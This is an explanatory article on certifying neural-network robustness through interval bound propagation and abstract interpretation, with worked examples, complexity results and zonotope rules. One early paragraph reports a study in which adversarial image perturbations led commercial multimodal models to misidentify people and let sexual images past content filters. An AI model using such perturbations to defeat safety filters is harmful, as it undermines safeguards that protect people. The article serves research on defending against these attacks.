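# Certified robustness of neural networks by interval bound propagation and abstract interpretation

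## What has to be proved, and where the methods came from

A neural network has certified robustness on a given input when there is a mathematical proof that no small change of a stated kind can alter its decision. Interval bound propagation and abstract interpretation are methods for finding such proofs. They pass a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, through the network in a single computation and return bounds that contain every possible output. If the bounds rule out a different decision, the proof is complete. Computer scientists developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s as a general theory for analysing ordinary programs, and interval bound propagation is its simplest application to neural networks. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, and a smaller part concerns networks that give steering advice to aircraft or control other machines.

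### The property

The standard object of study is a feed-forward ReLU classifier. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector v by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. That function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer outputs max(0, Wv + b). The last layer normally has no ReLU. It gives one score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, and every number in it can be inspected.

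Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that proving a network fully correct would require a mathematical definition of, for example, a picture of a cat, and that people train networks because they have no such definition. Robustness, the requirement that nearly identical inputs get the same answer, is weaker but can be stated exactly. It is the most-studied property of neural networks, partly because it makes sense for almost any task and partly because ordinary networks clearly lack it.

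*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly neural networks lack robustness. The team used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would move an image into a wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On one small network for handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors, and noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the images. Adversarial examples are therefore very close to the original image but extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

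The weakness persists after more than a decade of research. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used an old, standard attack method to compute small pixel changes on publicly available image encoders, then sent the altered pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Attacks meant to make a model misidentify a person or let a sexual image through a filter succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

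A robustness guarantee applies only to a specified set of changes to the input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started by fixing a set of allowed perturbations for each input, then required the network to behave well on all of them. The usual set for an image x is the ℓ∞ ball B(x, ε), which contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a radius ε. This ball only crudely approximates the set of images that look the same as x to a person, and Mądry and colleagues already called for better sets. Typical radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reported results at all three radii in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

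Write s(x′, k) for the score that the network gives class k on input x′, and let y be the correct class. The margin over a rival class j is the difference

m(x′, j) = s(x′, y) − s(x′, j).

A positive margin means that y beats j. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, when

min m(x′, j) > 0, taken over all x′ in B(x, ε) and all classes j ≠ y.

A certificate is a proof that the worst-case margin is positive. The proof is local, meaning that it covers only the inputs near one image, so each image needs its own proof. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also tried a global version, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but they managed it only for small networks.

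### Why tests and attacks cannot settle it

Testing can check only finitely many of the infinitely many points in the perturbation set. Restricting the set to images with 256 grey levels makes it finite but still leaves too many to test. With ε = 0.1, every pixel of an MNIST digit has at least 26 permitted values, so the set around one digit contains more than 10^1,100 distinct images.

An attack searches the set more cleverly. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and computes how the loss, the penalty that training tries to keep low, would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

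x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)).

The attack repeats this step many times and usually restarts from several random points. Adversarial training uses the inputs that PGD finds as training data.

PGD evaluates the network only at points in the set, so the smallest margin it finds is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. A negative margin therefore disproves robustness. If PGD finds only positive margins, a point it did not evaluate could still have a negative one, so proving robustness requires a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

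The exact worst-case margin is unknown, but an attack gives an upper bound on it, and a verifier, a program that looks for certificates, gives a lower bound. If the attack's bound is 0.8 and the verifier's is 0.3, the margin lies between them, so it is positive and the image is certified. If the verifier's bound is −0.5 instead, the margin could be positive or negative, so the image is neither certified nor shown to be vulnerable. A stronger attack might then lower the upper bound below zero, or a more careful calculation might raise the lower bound above zero, but they cannot both happen for the same image.

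Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD comes close to the true worst case. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist, and Gowal and colleagues show such a case. They tested a small network that appeared robust on an image of an eight. 200 steps of PGD with 10 restarts at ε = 0.1 failed to change the network's classification, but exhaustive search over the same set of perturbed images found one that the network classified as a two.

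PGD can miss adversarial examples partly because it maximises the loss, which is only a substitute for the classification error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the loss is an upper bound on the error, so even a perturbation that maximises the loss may not change the class. A defence can also spoil the gradients that the attack follows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without certificates from one machine-learning conference. It found that seven relied on this effect to appear robust, and that new attacks could get around it.

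### What a verifier promises

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) sort verification methods by this distinction in *When to Trust AI*. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which gives no information about the network because the image may have an adversarial example nearby or the bounds may have been too loose. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would still be sound, so an incomplete method must also be judged by how often it succeeds and how little computation it needs.

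Researchers judge whole networks by two percentages. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier also certifies as robust at the stated radius. Both conditions are needed because a classifier that gives every input the same class is completely robust but nearly useless, as *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) observes.

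For networks without certificates, the usual measure is robust accuracy, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines as the share of the full test set that stays correctly classified under attack. The true share of robust, correctly classified inputs lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy, because the worst-case margin for each input lies between the verifier's lower bound and the margin the attack finds. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a cheaper method when time ran out, and counted every image still undecided as a failure, so their figures can only understate robustness.

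### How hard the exact question is

A complete verifier would be the obvious choice if it were always fast, but for ReLU networks it cannot be unless P = NP. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. Once we fix which of these each ReLU does, the network is a linear function of its input, and finding its smallest margin is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations.

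Katz and colleagues showed that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete: checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Their argument translates a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates a clause with conditions a, b and c:

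1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

Each clause evaluates to 1 if at least one of its conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The values of n clauses sum to n exactly when every clause holds, so a program that could decide whether the network ever outputs n could also solve 3-SAT. Further ReLUs keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof, including a missing bound on how many digits a counterexample might need.

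Robustness is the opposite question, whether no counterexample exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies it as coNP-complete for interval properties of ReLU networks. A single counterexample is enough to refute robustness, but a proof may in the worst case have to account for exponentially many cases. Katz and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft that had 300 ReLUs. Around one input, their program found a counterexample at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed 609 seconds to prove that none existed at radius 0.025. Around another, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

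Verification remains hard even for restricted networks and approximate answers. Sälzer and Lange proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), deciding whether a property holds for every input remains coNP-complete for networks only four units wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. Nor is the difficulty limited to networks with precisely aligned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and bias and proved that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier becomes fast on average for every starting network.

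These results concern the worst case, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not show typical trained networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive. The results do rule out a method that is sound, complete and fast on every network; interval bound propagation and related methods give up completeness.

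### From interval arithmetic to certified training

Computing with ranges is much older than the networks it is now used to certify. Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis* set out an arithmetic that replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the bounds on a result account for rounding and measurement errors. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7. Moore's arithmetic can also give bounds that are wider than necessary. The same rules put a − a between −1 and 1, although the true answer is 0, because the arithmetic does not record that both terms are the same quantity.

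Patrick and Radhia Cousot generalised this kind of reasoning to computer programs in 1977, under the name abstract interpretation. No tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so any automatic tool must accept some limitation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of a program's possible states with a simpler, larger set that a computer can handle. Any property that holds for every state in the larger set also holds for the program. However, the analysis can raise false alarms when the larger set contains an error that the program can never reach. Astrée, an analyser built on abstract interpretation, is used in industry to check aircraft control software of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

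Katz and colleagues credit Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with an early attempt to verify neural networks in 2010. Their method approximated the network piece by piece, refined the approximation whenever it produced a spurious counterexample, and handled at most 20 hidden units. Three papers from 2018 brought the field to a useful scale. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues used abstract interpretation to analyse a network as a program, and presented the result as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev made the analysis part of training in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced DiffAI. Gowal and colleagues then showed that the simplest version, with one interval per unit, could outperform more elaborate methods if the training was done carefully. This version takes about as much computation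 as running the network twice, and their largest model for CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden units.

These papers use the bounds in two ways. AI2 checks a network that has already been trained, whatever its weights. On an ordinary network, the intervals are often far too wide to prove anything. DiffAI and interval bound propagation put the bounds into the training objective, so that training lowers a provable limit on the worst-case loss and produces weights for which the fast check succeeds. Such a network is called robust "by construction" in this sense, but training does not certify it. The verifier still has to run on each input, and it will fail on some of them. The phrase does distinguish this approach from a runtime monitor, which watches a network in operation for unfamiliar internal values and proves nothing about it beforehand.

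## Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in one layer of a network, then uses those bounds to compute the bounds for the next layer. The bounds on a layer describe a box, a set with one interval for each coordinate. The perturbation set B(x, ε) is already a box, so the input bounds are exact. The calculation ends with a lower bound on each margin. The method is crude, but according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the best current methods for certified training still depend on it.

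### The rules

One can write a box using its lower and upper ends, l and u, or its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. Gowal and colleagues switch between the two forms because the centre and radius are more convenient for affine layers and the ends for activations.

**Affine layers.** An affine layer computes Wv + b. If v lies in a box with centre μ and radius r, the output lies in a box with

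centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. To see why, write v = μ + d, where each entry d_j lies between −r_j and r_j. Output i equals its value at the centre plus a sum of terms W_ij d_j. Each term is at most |W_ij| r_j, and it reaches that limit when d_j sits at the upper end of its range (for a positive weight) or the lower end (for a negative one). The coordinates of a box vary independently, so all the terms can reach their limits at the same time. The interval for each output is therefore exact, in the sense that no narrower interval contains every possible value. *InTAct*, a method for training networks on a sequence of tasks, relies on this fact. As *InTAct* (2025) explains, bounds on a single affine layer are exact because each input coordinate enters each output only once.

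**Activations.** ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease as their input grows. Each takes its smallest value at the lower end of an interval and its largest at the upper end, so applying the function to both ends gives the exact output interval. A ReLU turns [−0.2, 2.2] into [0, 2.2] and [−3, −1] into [0, 0], which removes all uncertainty about the second unit.

**The last layer.** The simplest way to bound a margin is to compute an interval for every score, then subtract the upper bound on the rival's score from the lower bound on the correct one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe IBP in this form. Gowal and colleagues get a better bound by subtracting first. The last layer has no activation, so the margin is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer h:

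m = (W_y − W_j)h + (b_y − b_j),

where W_y and W_j are the rows of W for the correct class y and the rival j. The affine rule then applies to this single row of weights. Suppose the scores are 2h₁ + 1.5 and h₁ + h₂, and both hidden units lie in [0.4, 1.6]. Separate bounds give a margin of at least 2.3 − 3.2 = −0.9. Subtracting first gives h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, which is at least 0.3, because one copy of h₁ cancels before the intervals come in. The merged bound is never worse than the separate one. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, merging gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for small networks.

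IBP is sound because each rule returns a box that contains every output the layer can produce from inputs in the previous box. By induction over the layers, the true margin lies within its computed bounds.

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network. One pass carries the centres and the other carries the radii, with |W| in place of W and no biases. Propagating the lower and upper bounds directly would take four matrix multiplications per affine layer instead of two. Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small MNIST network on one graphics card. Each pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with a more elaborate certified method. IBP also uses little memory. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval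 Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the standard software for CROWN, which bounds neurons with linear functions, needed substantially more memory than IBP.

### A worked network

The following network is small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, centred at x = (1, 0), and two hidden units:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, a₁) and h₂ = max(0, a₂)

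m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5.

The output m is the margin over the only other class. At the unperturbed input, both hidden units equal 1 and m is 1.5, so the network classifies it correctly. The network is robust around this input if m stays positive whenever each input moves by at most ε = 0.6.

Every entry of |W| in the first layer is 1, so each a has centre 1 and radius 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which gives the interval [−0.2, 2.2]. The ReLU raises the lower bounds to 0, so the margin is at least 0 − 2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7.

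| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| x₂ | [−0.6, 0.6] | [−0.6, 0.6] |
| a₁ and a₂ | [−0.2, 2.2] | [−0.2, 2.2] |
| h₁ and h₂ | [0, 2.2] | [0, 2.2] |
| m | [−0.7, 3.7] | [0.3, 2.7] |

The network is robust at ε = 0.6 because the margin m is positive over the whole perturbation set, but the IBP bound of −0.7 is too loose to prove it. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals 2x₂, which is at least −1.2. Applying ReLU to two numbers never increases the difference between them, so h₁ − h₂ is also at least −1.2, and m is at least 0.3. The input (1, −0.6) attains this minimum, with h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 1.6.

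The same calculation works for other radii. For ε up to 0.5, both hidden units stay active over the whole set, and IBP gives m ≥ 1.5 − 4ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.375. The true minimum is 1.5 − 2ε, which stays positive until ε reaches 0.75. Between 0.375 and 0.75 the network is robust but its IBP bound is zero or negative, so IBP certifies exactly half of the radius over which the property holds.

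### The dependency problem

Every interval in the table is exact except the last, so the whole loss of precision occurs when the calculation combines h₁ and h₂. A margin of −0.7 requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2.2 together, but the only input that gives h₂ = 2.2 is (1.6, −0.6), where h₁ = 1. IBP still includes this impossible combination because separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ don't record which values occur together.

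Interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they are functions of the same inputs, which is called the dependency problem. This is also why Moore's rules fail to reduce a − a to zero. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. The hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove that it never exceeds 20. The output can't actually reach 22, because x and y would have to take their largest values in one hidden unit and their smallest in the other. Subtracting the formulas first gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16 and so proves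 the property. The paper also shows that narrower input intervals reduce the error. Cutting the input range in half and bounding each half separately shrinks the combined output interval to [2, 20], which is just narrow enough to prove the property.

For networks without activations, the size of the loss has a simple formula. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices and ε the radius of the input box. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that IBP and the smallest possible output box have the same centre but different radii:

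smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

To get the smallest box, one multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation. In the worked network with ε at most 0.5, x₁ is connected to the margin by two paths, with weight +1 through a₁ and −1 through a₂. These weights cancel, so x₁ has no effect on the margin, but IBP adds their absolute values and gives x₁ a weight of 2. The two paths from x₂ both have weight +1, so IBP correctly gives x₂ a weight of 2. The resulting interval for the margin has radius 4ε instead of 2ε.

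The formula also shows when IBP is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that the two boxes agree for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them contribute with the same sign. A network with no negative weights meets this condition, but it can represent far fewer functions than an unrestricted network. The ratio of the two radii is called the propagation tightness, which is 1/2 for the worked network at small radii.

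Reducing ε shrinks the absolute error but does not remove this kind of looseness. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that the ratio of IBP's bound on the margin's decrease to the largest decrease that can actually occur tends to a constant as ε goes to zero. This constant is at least 1 and equals the sum of the absolute effects along all paths divided by the true sensitivity of the margin. For the worked network, it is 4/2 = 2.

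### The wrapping effect

The wrapping effect is the loss of precision that builds up when a calculation encloses a set in a new box at every step. The first layer of the worked network tilts the square of possible inputs by 45 degrees and enlarges it. At ε = 0.6, the possible pairs (a₁, a₂) form a diamond with corners at (2.2, 1), (1, 2.2), (−0.2, 1) and (1, −0.2). The smallest box around this diamond has twice its area, and IBP's worst case is the box corner (−0.2, 2.2), well outside the diamond. The box includes impossible corners because it bounds a₁ and a₂ separately, without capturing how they are related. In such a shallow network, wrapping and dependency therefore describe the same loss.

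The loss of precision compounds in a deeper network. At each later layer, IBP starts from a box that already contains impossible points, maps them along with the real ones, and encloses the result in another box. For example, if each layer only rotates the plane by 45 degrees, eight layers return a square centred on the origin to its starting position. But every entry of the rotation matrix has absolute value 1/√2, so each layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2. After eight layers, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

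*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) works out the same effect in n dimensions for random orthogonal matrices, which, like rotations, preserve lengths. One such layer multiplies the radius of the box by roughly √(2n/π). A stack of k layers is itself a single orthogonal map, so the smallest box around its output is still only about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box, but IBP applies the factor k times. With 100 units per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers IBP gives a width about 4,000 times too large. For networks trained in the ordinary way, Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which tracks linear relations between units and is exact at affine layers.

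The IBP box can grow without limit while the true set stays small. Xie and Alanwar give a two-dimensional example, based on one of Moore's, in which every step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15%, and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state never moves further than about 4.7ε from the origin. But every matrix entry has absolute value 0.6, so the absolute values in each row sum to 1.2, and the radius of the IBP box after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 93ε after 20 steps. This growth matters especially for recurrent networks, which apply a similar step many times. Xie and Alanwar also state that, for a fixed sequence of matrices, propagating boxes step by step loses no precision exactly when taking absolute values of the entries before multiplying the matrices gives the same radius as taking them afterwards, as it does for diagonal and for non-negative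 matrices.

Ordinary networks do not consist of rotations, but their widths grow for a similar reason. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much wider the average interval becomes per layer in a network with random initial weights. If each unit has n inputs, the factor is

(n/2) × (average absolute weight).

The n comes from adding up n absolute values. The 1/2 comes from the ReLU, which on average halves the width when the weights are symmetric around zero. Under a widely used initialisation, the factor equals √n/4, which is 6 for a 3 by 3 convolution over 64 channels (n = 576) and 45.25 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, the largest in the experiments of Shi and colleagues.

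Standard initialisations aim to keep ordinary signals about the same size from layer to layer, and can use fairly large weights because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The radii are multiplied by |W|, which has no negative entries, so their contributions add up without cancelling. Certified training therefore starts from bounds far too wide to be useful, which Shi and colleagues identify as one reason earlier methods needed hundreds of passes over the data before training settled.

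### Boxes around other quantities

The rules need an interval for each uncertain quantity, which can be something other than a pixel. Faza and colleagues apply IBP to networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. An engineer with only a few test results may know a material property only as a range, and wants a range for the resulting stress. The conventional method searches for the minimum and maximum separately at every point of the simulated object, while IBP computes both bounds for all points in one calculation. For text, Xie and Alanwar use a box containing the numerical representations of a word and up to eight of its synonyms, so one bound covers every combination of substitutions in a passage.

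A network's weights can also be intervals. The rule with |W| then no longer applies directly, because the layer multiplies intervals by intervals. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If a weight lies in [−1, 2] and its input in [3, 4], their product lies in [−4, 8].

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals of this kind to study which networks training could have produced if someone had changed up to n training examples. This matters when an attacker may have tampered with the data, when a person asks a company to delete their records, and when a privacy guarantee depends on how much one record can influence a prediction. Retraining on every possible dataset is infeasible, so the method keeps a box that contains every set of weights training could have reached so far.

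The box starts with zero width, at the known initial weights. Each training step then has four parts:

1. A forward pass with interval weights bounds the network's output on each example in the batch. If an attacker can alter the examples slightly, the inputs and labels are intervals as well.
2. A backward pass bounds the gradient of the loss for each example. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so an unstable ReLU, whose input could have either sign, contributes the interval [0, 1].
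3. The method combines these into bounds on the average gradient over the batch, allowing for the worst n changes.
4. Gradient descent subtracts the average gradient, multiplied by a step size α, from the weights. The new lower end of each weight is the old lower end minus α times the upper bound on the gradient, and the new upper end is the old upper end minus α times the lower bound.

The third part depends on what can happen to the data. Suppose four examples have gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 for one weight, and any one of them might be missing. The average gradient is largest without the 1, at about 3.67, and smallest without the 6, at 2. With a step size of 0.1, the interval for that weight widens by about 0.17. If an attacker can replace examples with arbitrary new ones, there is no finite bound, because even one new example could have a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues therefore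 clip every gradient entry to the range [−κ, κ] during training, so that n new examples can add at most nκ to the sum in either direction.

When training ends, IBP with interval weights can bound the margin on a test input. If the lower bound is positive, every network in the box classifies that input correctly, so no permitted change to the training data could have altered the prediction. The guarantee holds only if the order of the data, the initial weights and settings such as the step size stay the same. In principle, the forward and backward passes need about four times as much computation with interval arithmetic, but in practice the method typically added less than twice the running time of standard training.

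The dependency problem is more serious here than in a single forward pass. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) shows how it affects gradients, using a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The network always outputs 0, so its derivative is 0 everywhere, but the usual rules give the interval [−1, 1] at x = 0. The weight update also loses precision. Each step adds α times the width of the gradient interval to the width of the weight interval, so the box around the weights can never shrink, even when training pulls different starting points together. For example, a single weight θ with loss θ²/2 has gradient θ. With a step size of α = 0.1, each real update multiplies θ by 0.9, so a starting range of [−1, 1] narrows to about [−0.35, 0.35] in ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ in θ − 0.1θ as unrelated and widens the range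 to about [−2.6, 2.6].

The method of Sosnin and colleagues has a further source of looseness. Its bounds assume the worst n changes to the data separately for each weight, although a real change involves the same n examples for every weight. They found that useful guarantees often required larger batches, in which a few altered examples have less influence on the average, or fewer passes over the data. Guarantees were also weaker for classification with many classes than for regression or two-class problems, because intervals bound the usual multi-class loss poorly.

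## Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

IBP loses precision because a box, unlike some other shapes, cannot record how two units vary together. Abstract interpretation gives the condition that any shape and its rules must meet for the resulting bounds to be sound, so a designer can change the shape and keep the rest of the argument. Besides the box, a common choice is the zonotope, which tracks linear relations between units. On the worked network, the zonotope proves robustness at ε = 0.6, where IBP failed.

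### The soundness condition

Applying a layer's function f to every vector in a set S produces the output set f(S). Such sets are usually infinite, so a program cannot store them point by point. Instead, it stores an abstract element, a short description of a set from a fixed family called the abstract domain. The concretisation map γ maps each description to the set it describes. For boxes, the description is a pair of vectors (l, u), and γ(l, u) is the set of all vectors v that lie between l and u in each coordinate.

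An abstract transformer f# takes a description a of a set before the layer and returns a description of a set after it. The transformer is sound if, for every a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The returned set contains every output the layer can produce from the original set. This condition must hold for all abstract elements, not just those that arise for one image, so a designer needs to prove it only once for each type of layer.

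Sound transformers compose. Suppose f# and g# are sound for two consecutive layers f and g. Then

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The first step holds because f# is sound and because applying g to a larger set cannot remove any outputs. The second step applies the soundness of g# to f#(a). Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a transformer N# for the whole network N, with N(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(N#(a)). If γ(a) contains the perturbation set and every margin is positive throughout γ(N#(a)), the network is robust. If some point in γ(N#(a)) has a negative margin, the answer is "unknown", because the network may never produce that point.

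IBP is abstract interpretation with boxes as the domain. The rule with |W| is the transformer for affine layers, and the transformer for activations applies the activation to both ends of an interval. Each transformer returns the smallest possible box for its own layer. Their composition is still sound, but it may not return the smallest possible box because of the wrapping effect.

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of domain with four points: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope contains seven, and their polyhedron, a shape with arbitrary flat sides, contains five. Suppose the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, and we want to prove the result is at least −2. The true minimum over the four points is −1. The box gives a lower bound of −3, which is too loose, while the zonotope gives −2 and the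 polyhedron −1.

The classical theory also uses an abstraction function, which maps any set to an abstract element that contains it. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) point out in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that no general procedure computes one directly for zonotopes. The method still works as long as each transformer is sound, and an analyser can always enclose a set in a box and convert the box to a zonotope. The usual perturbation set is already a box, and every box is a zonotope, so the conversion loses no precision.

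### Zonotopes and affine layers

A zonotope is a set of vectors of the form

v = c + Ge, where every entry of e lies between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the entries of e are the error terms. The entry G_ij gives the effect of error term j on coordinate i. An error term shared by two coordinates moves them in the same direction if their entries in G have the same sign, and in opposite directions if the signs differ. Coordinate i ranges over an interval with centre c_i and radius Σ_j |G_ij|. A box is the special case in which no two coordinates share an error term.

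An affine layer maps the zonotope to

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e.

The result is another zonotope with the same error terms and is exactly the set of possible outputs. The calculation takes absolute values only at the end, when it converts the zonotope to an interval, so positive and negative effects of the same error term can cancel first. In a network without activations, this gives the smallest possible output box, of radius |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε. The eight 45-degree rotations that made the IBP box 16 times too wide return the zonotope to its original size.

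As in IBP, it helps to subtract the scores before computing an interval, and with zonotopes, error terms from any earlier layer can cancel. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, the scores 3e₁ + 2e₂ − 2 and e₁ + 2e₂ have overlapping intervals, but their difference, 2e₁ − 2, is never positive. Their analyser, PyRAT, adds a layer to the end of the network to compute such differences.

### The rule for an unstable ReLU

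If a ReLU's input a lies in an interval [l, u] with l ≥ 0, the output equals a and the zonotope is unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so no linear function of the error terms can match it. The abstract transformer instead encloses the graph between two parallel lines, representing the output as a linear function of a plus one new error term that covers the distance between the lines.

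To find the best lines, take any slope s between 0 and 1 and consider the difference ReLU(a) − sa. Its smallest value is 0, at a = 0. Its largest value occurs at one of the ends of the interval, where it equals −sl or (1 − s)u. The band between the lines is narrowest when these two values are equal, which gives

s = u/(u − l).

Both values then equal d = −ul/(u − l), a positive number because l is negative. Therefore

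sa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ sa + d,

and the transformer returns

sa + d/2 + (d/2)e_new.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The rule is sound because every point of the graph corresponds to some value of e_new between −1 and 1. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the rule in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), built it into a system called DeepZ, and designed similar rules for tanh and the sigmoid. DeepZ reached 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units.

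Smooth activations such as the sigmoid are not exactly linear on any interval, so every sigmoid unit adds an error term. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, can be written with ReLUs using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. This takes one ReLU for each comparison of two values, while an older conversion used three, each of which could add an error term.

### The worked network again

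The inputs of the worked network at ε = 0.6 are

x₁ = 1 + 0.6e₁ and x₂ = 0.6e₂.

The first layer adds and subtracts them:

a₁ = 1 + 0.6e₁ + 0.6e₂

a₂ = 1 + 0.6e₁ − 0.6e₂.

These expressions describe the tilted square exactly, without the empty corners of the IBP box. Each still ranges over [−0.2, 2.2], so both ReLUs are unstable, with s = 2.2/2.4 ≈ 0.917 and d = 0.44/2.4 ≈ 0.183. The transformer gives

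h₁ ≈ 1.008 + 0.55e₁ + 0.55e₂ + 0.092e₃

h₂ ≈ 1.008 + 0.55e₁ − 0.55e₂ + 0.092e₄.

In the margin m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, the centres and the e₁ terms cancel:

m ≈ 1.5 + 1.1e₂ + 0.092e₃ − 0.092e₄.

The smallest value is 1.5 − 1.1 − 0.183 ≈ 0.217. It is positive, so the network is certified at ε = 0.6. IBP's bound was −0.7, and the true minimum is 0.3.

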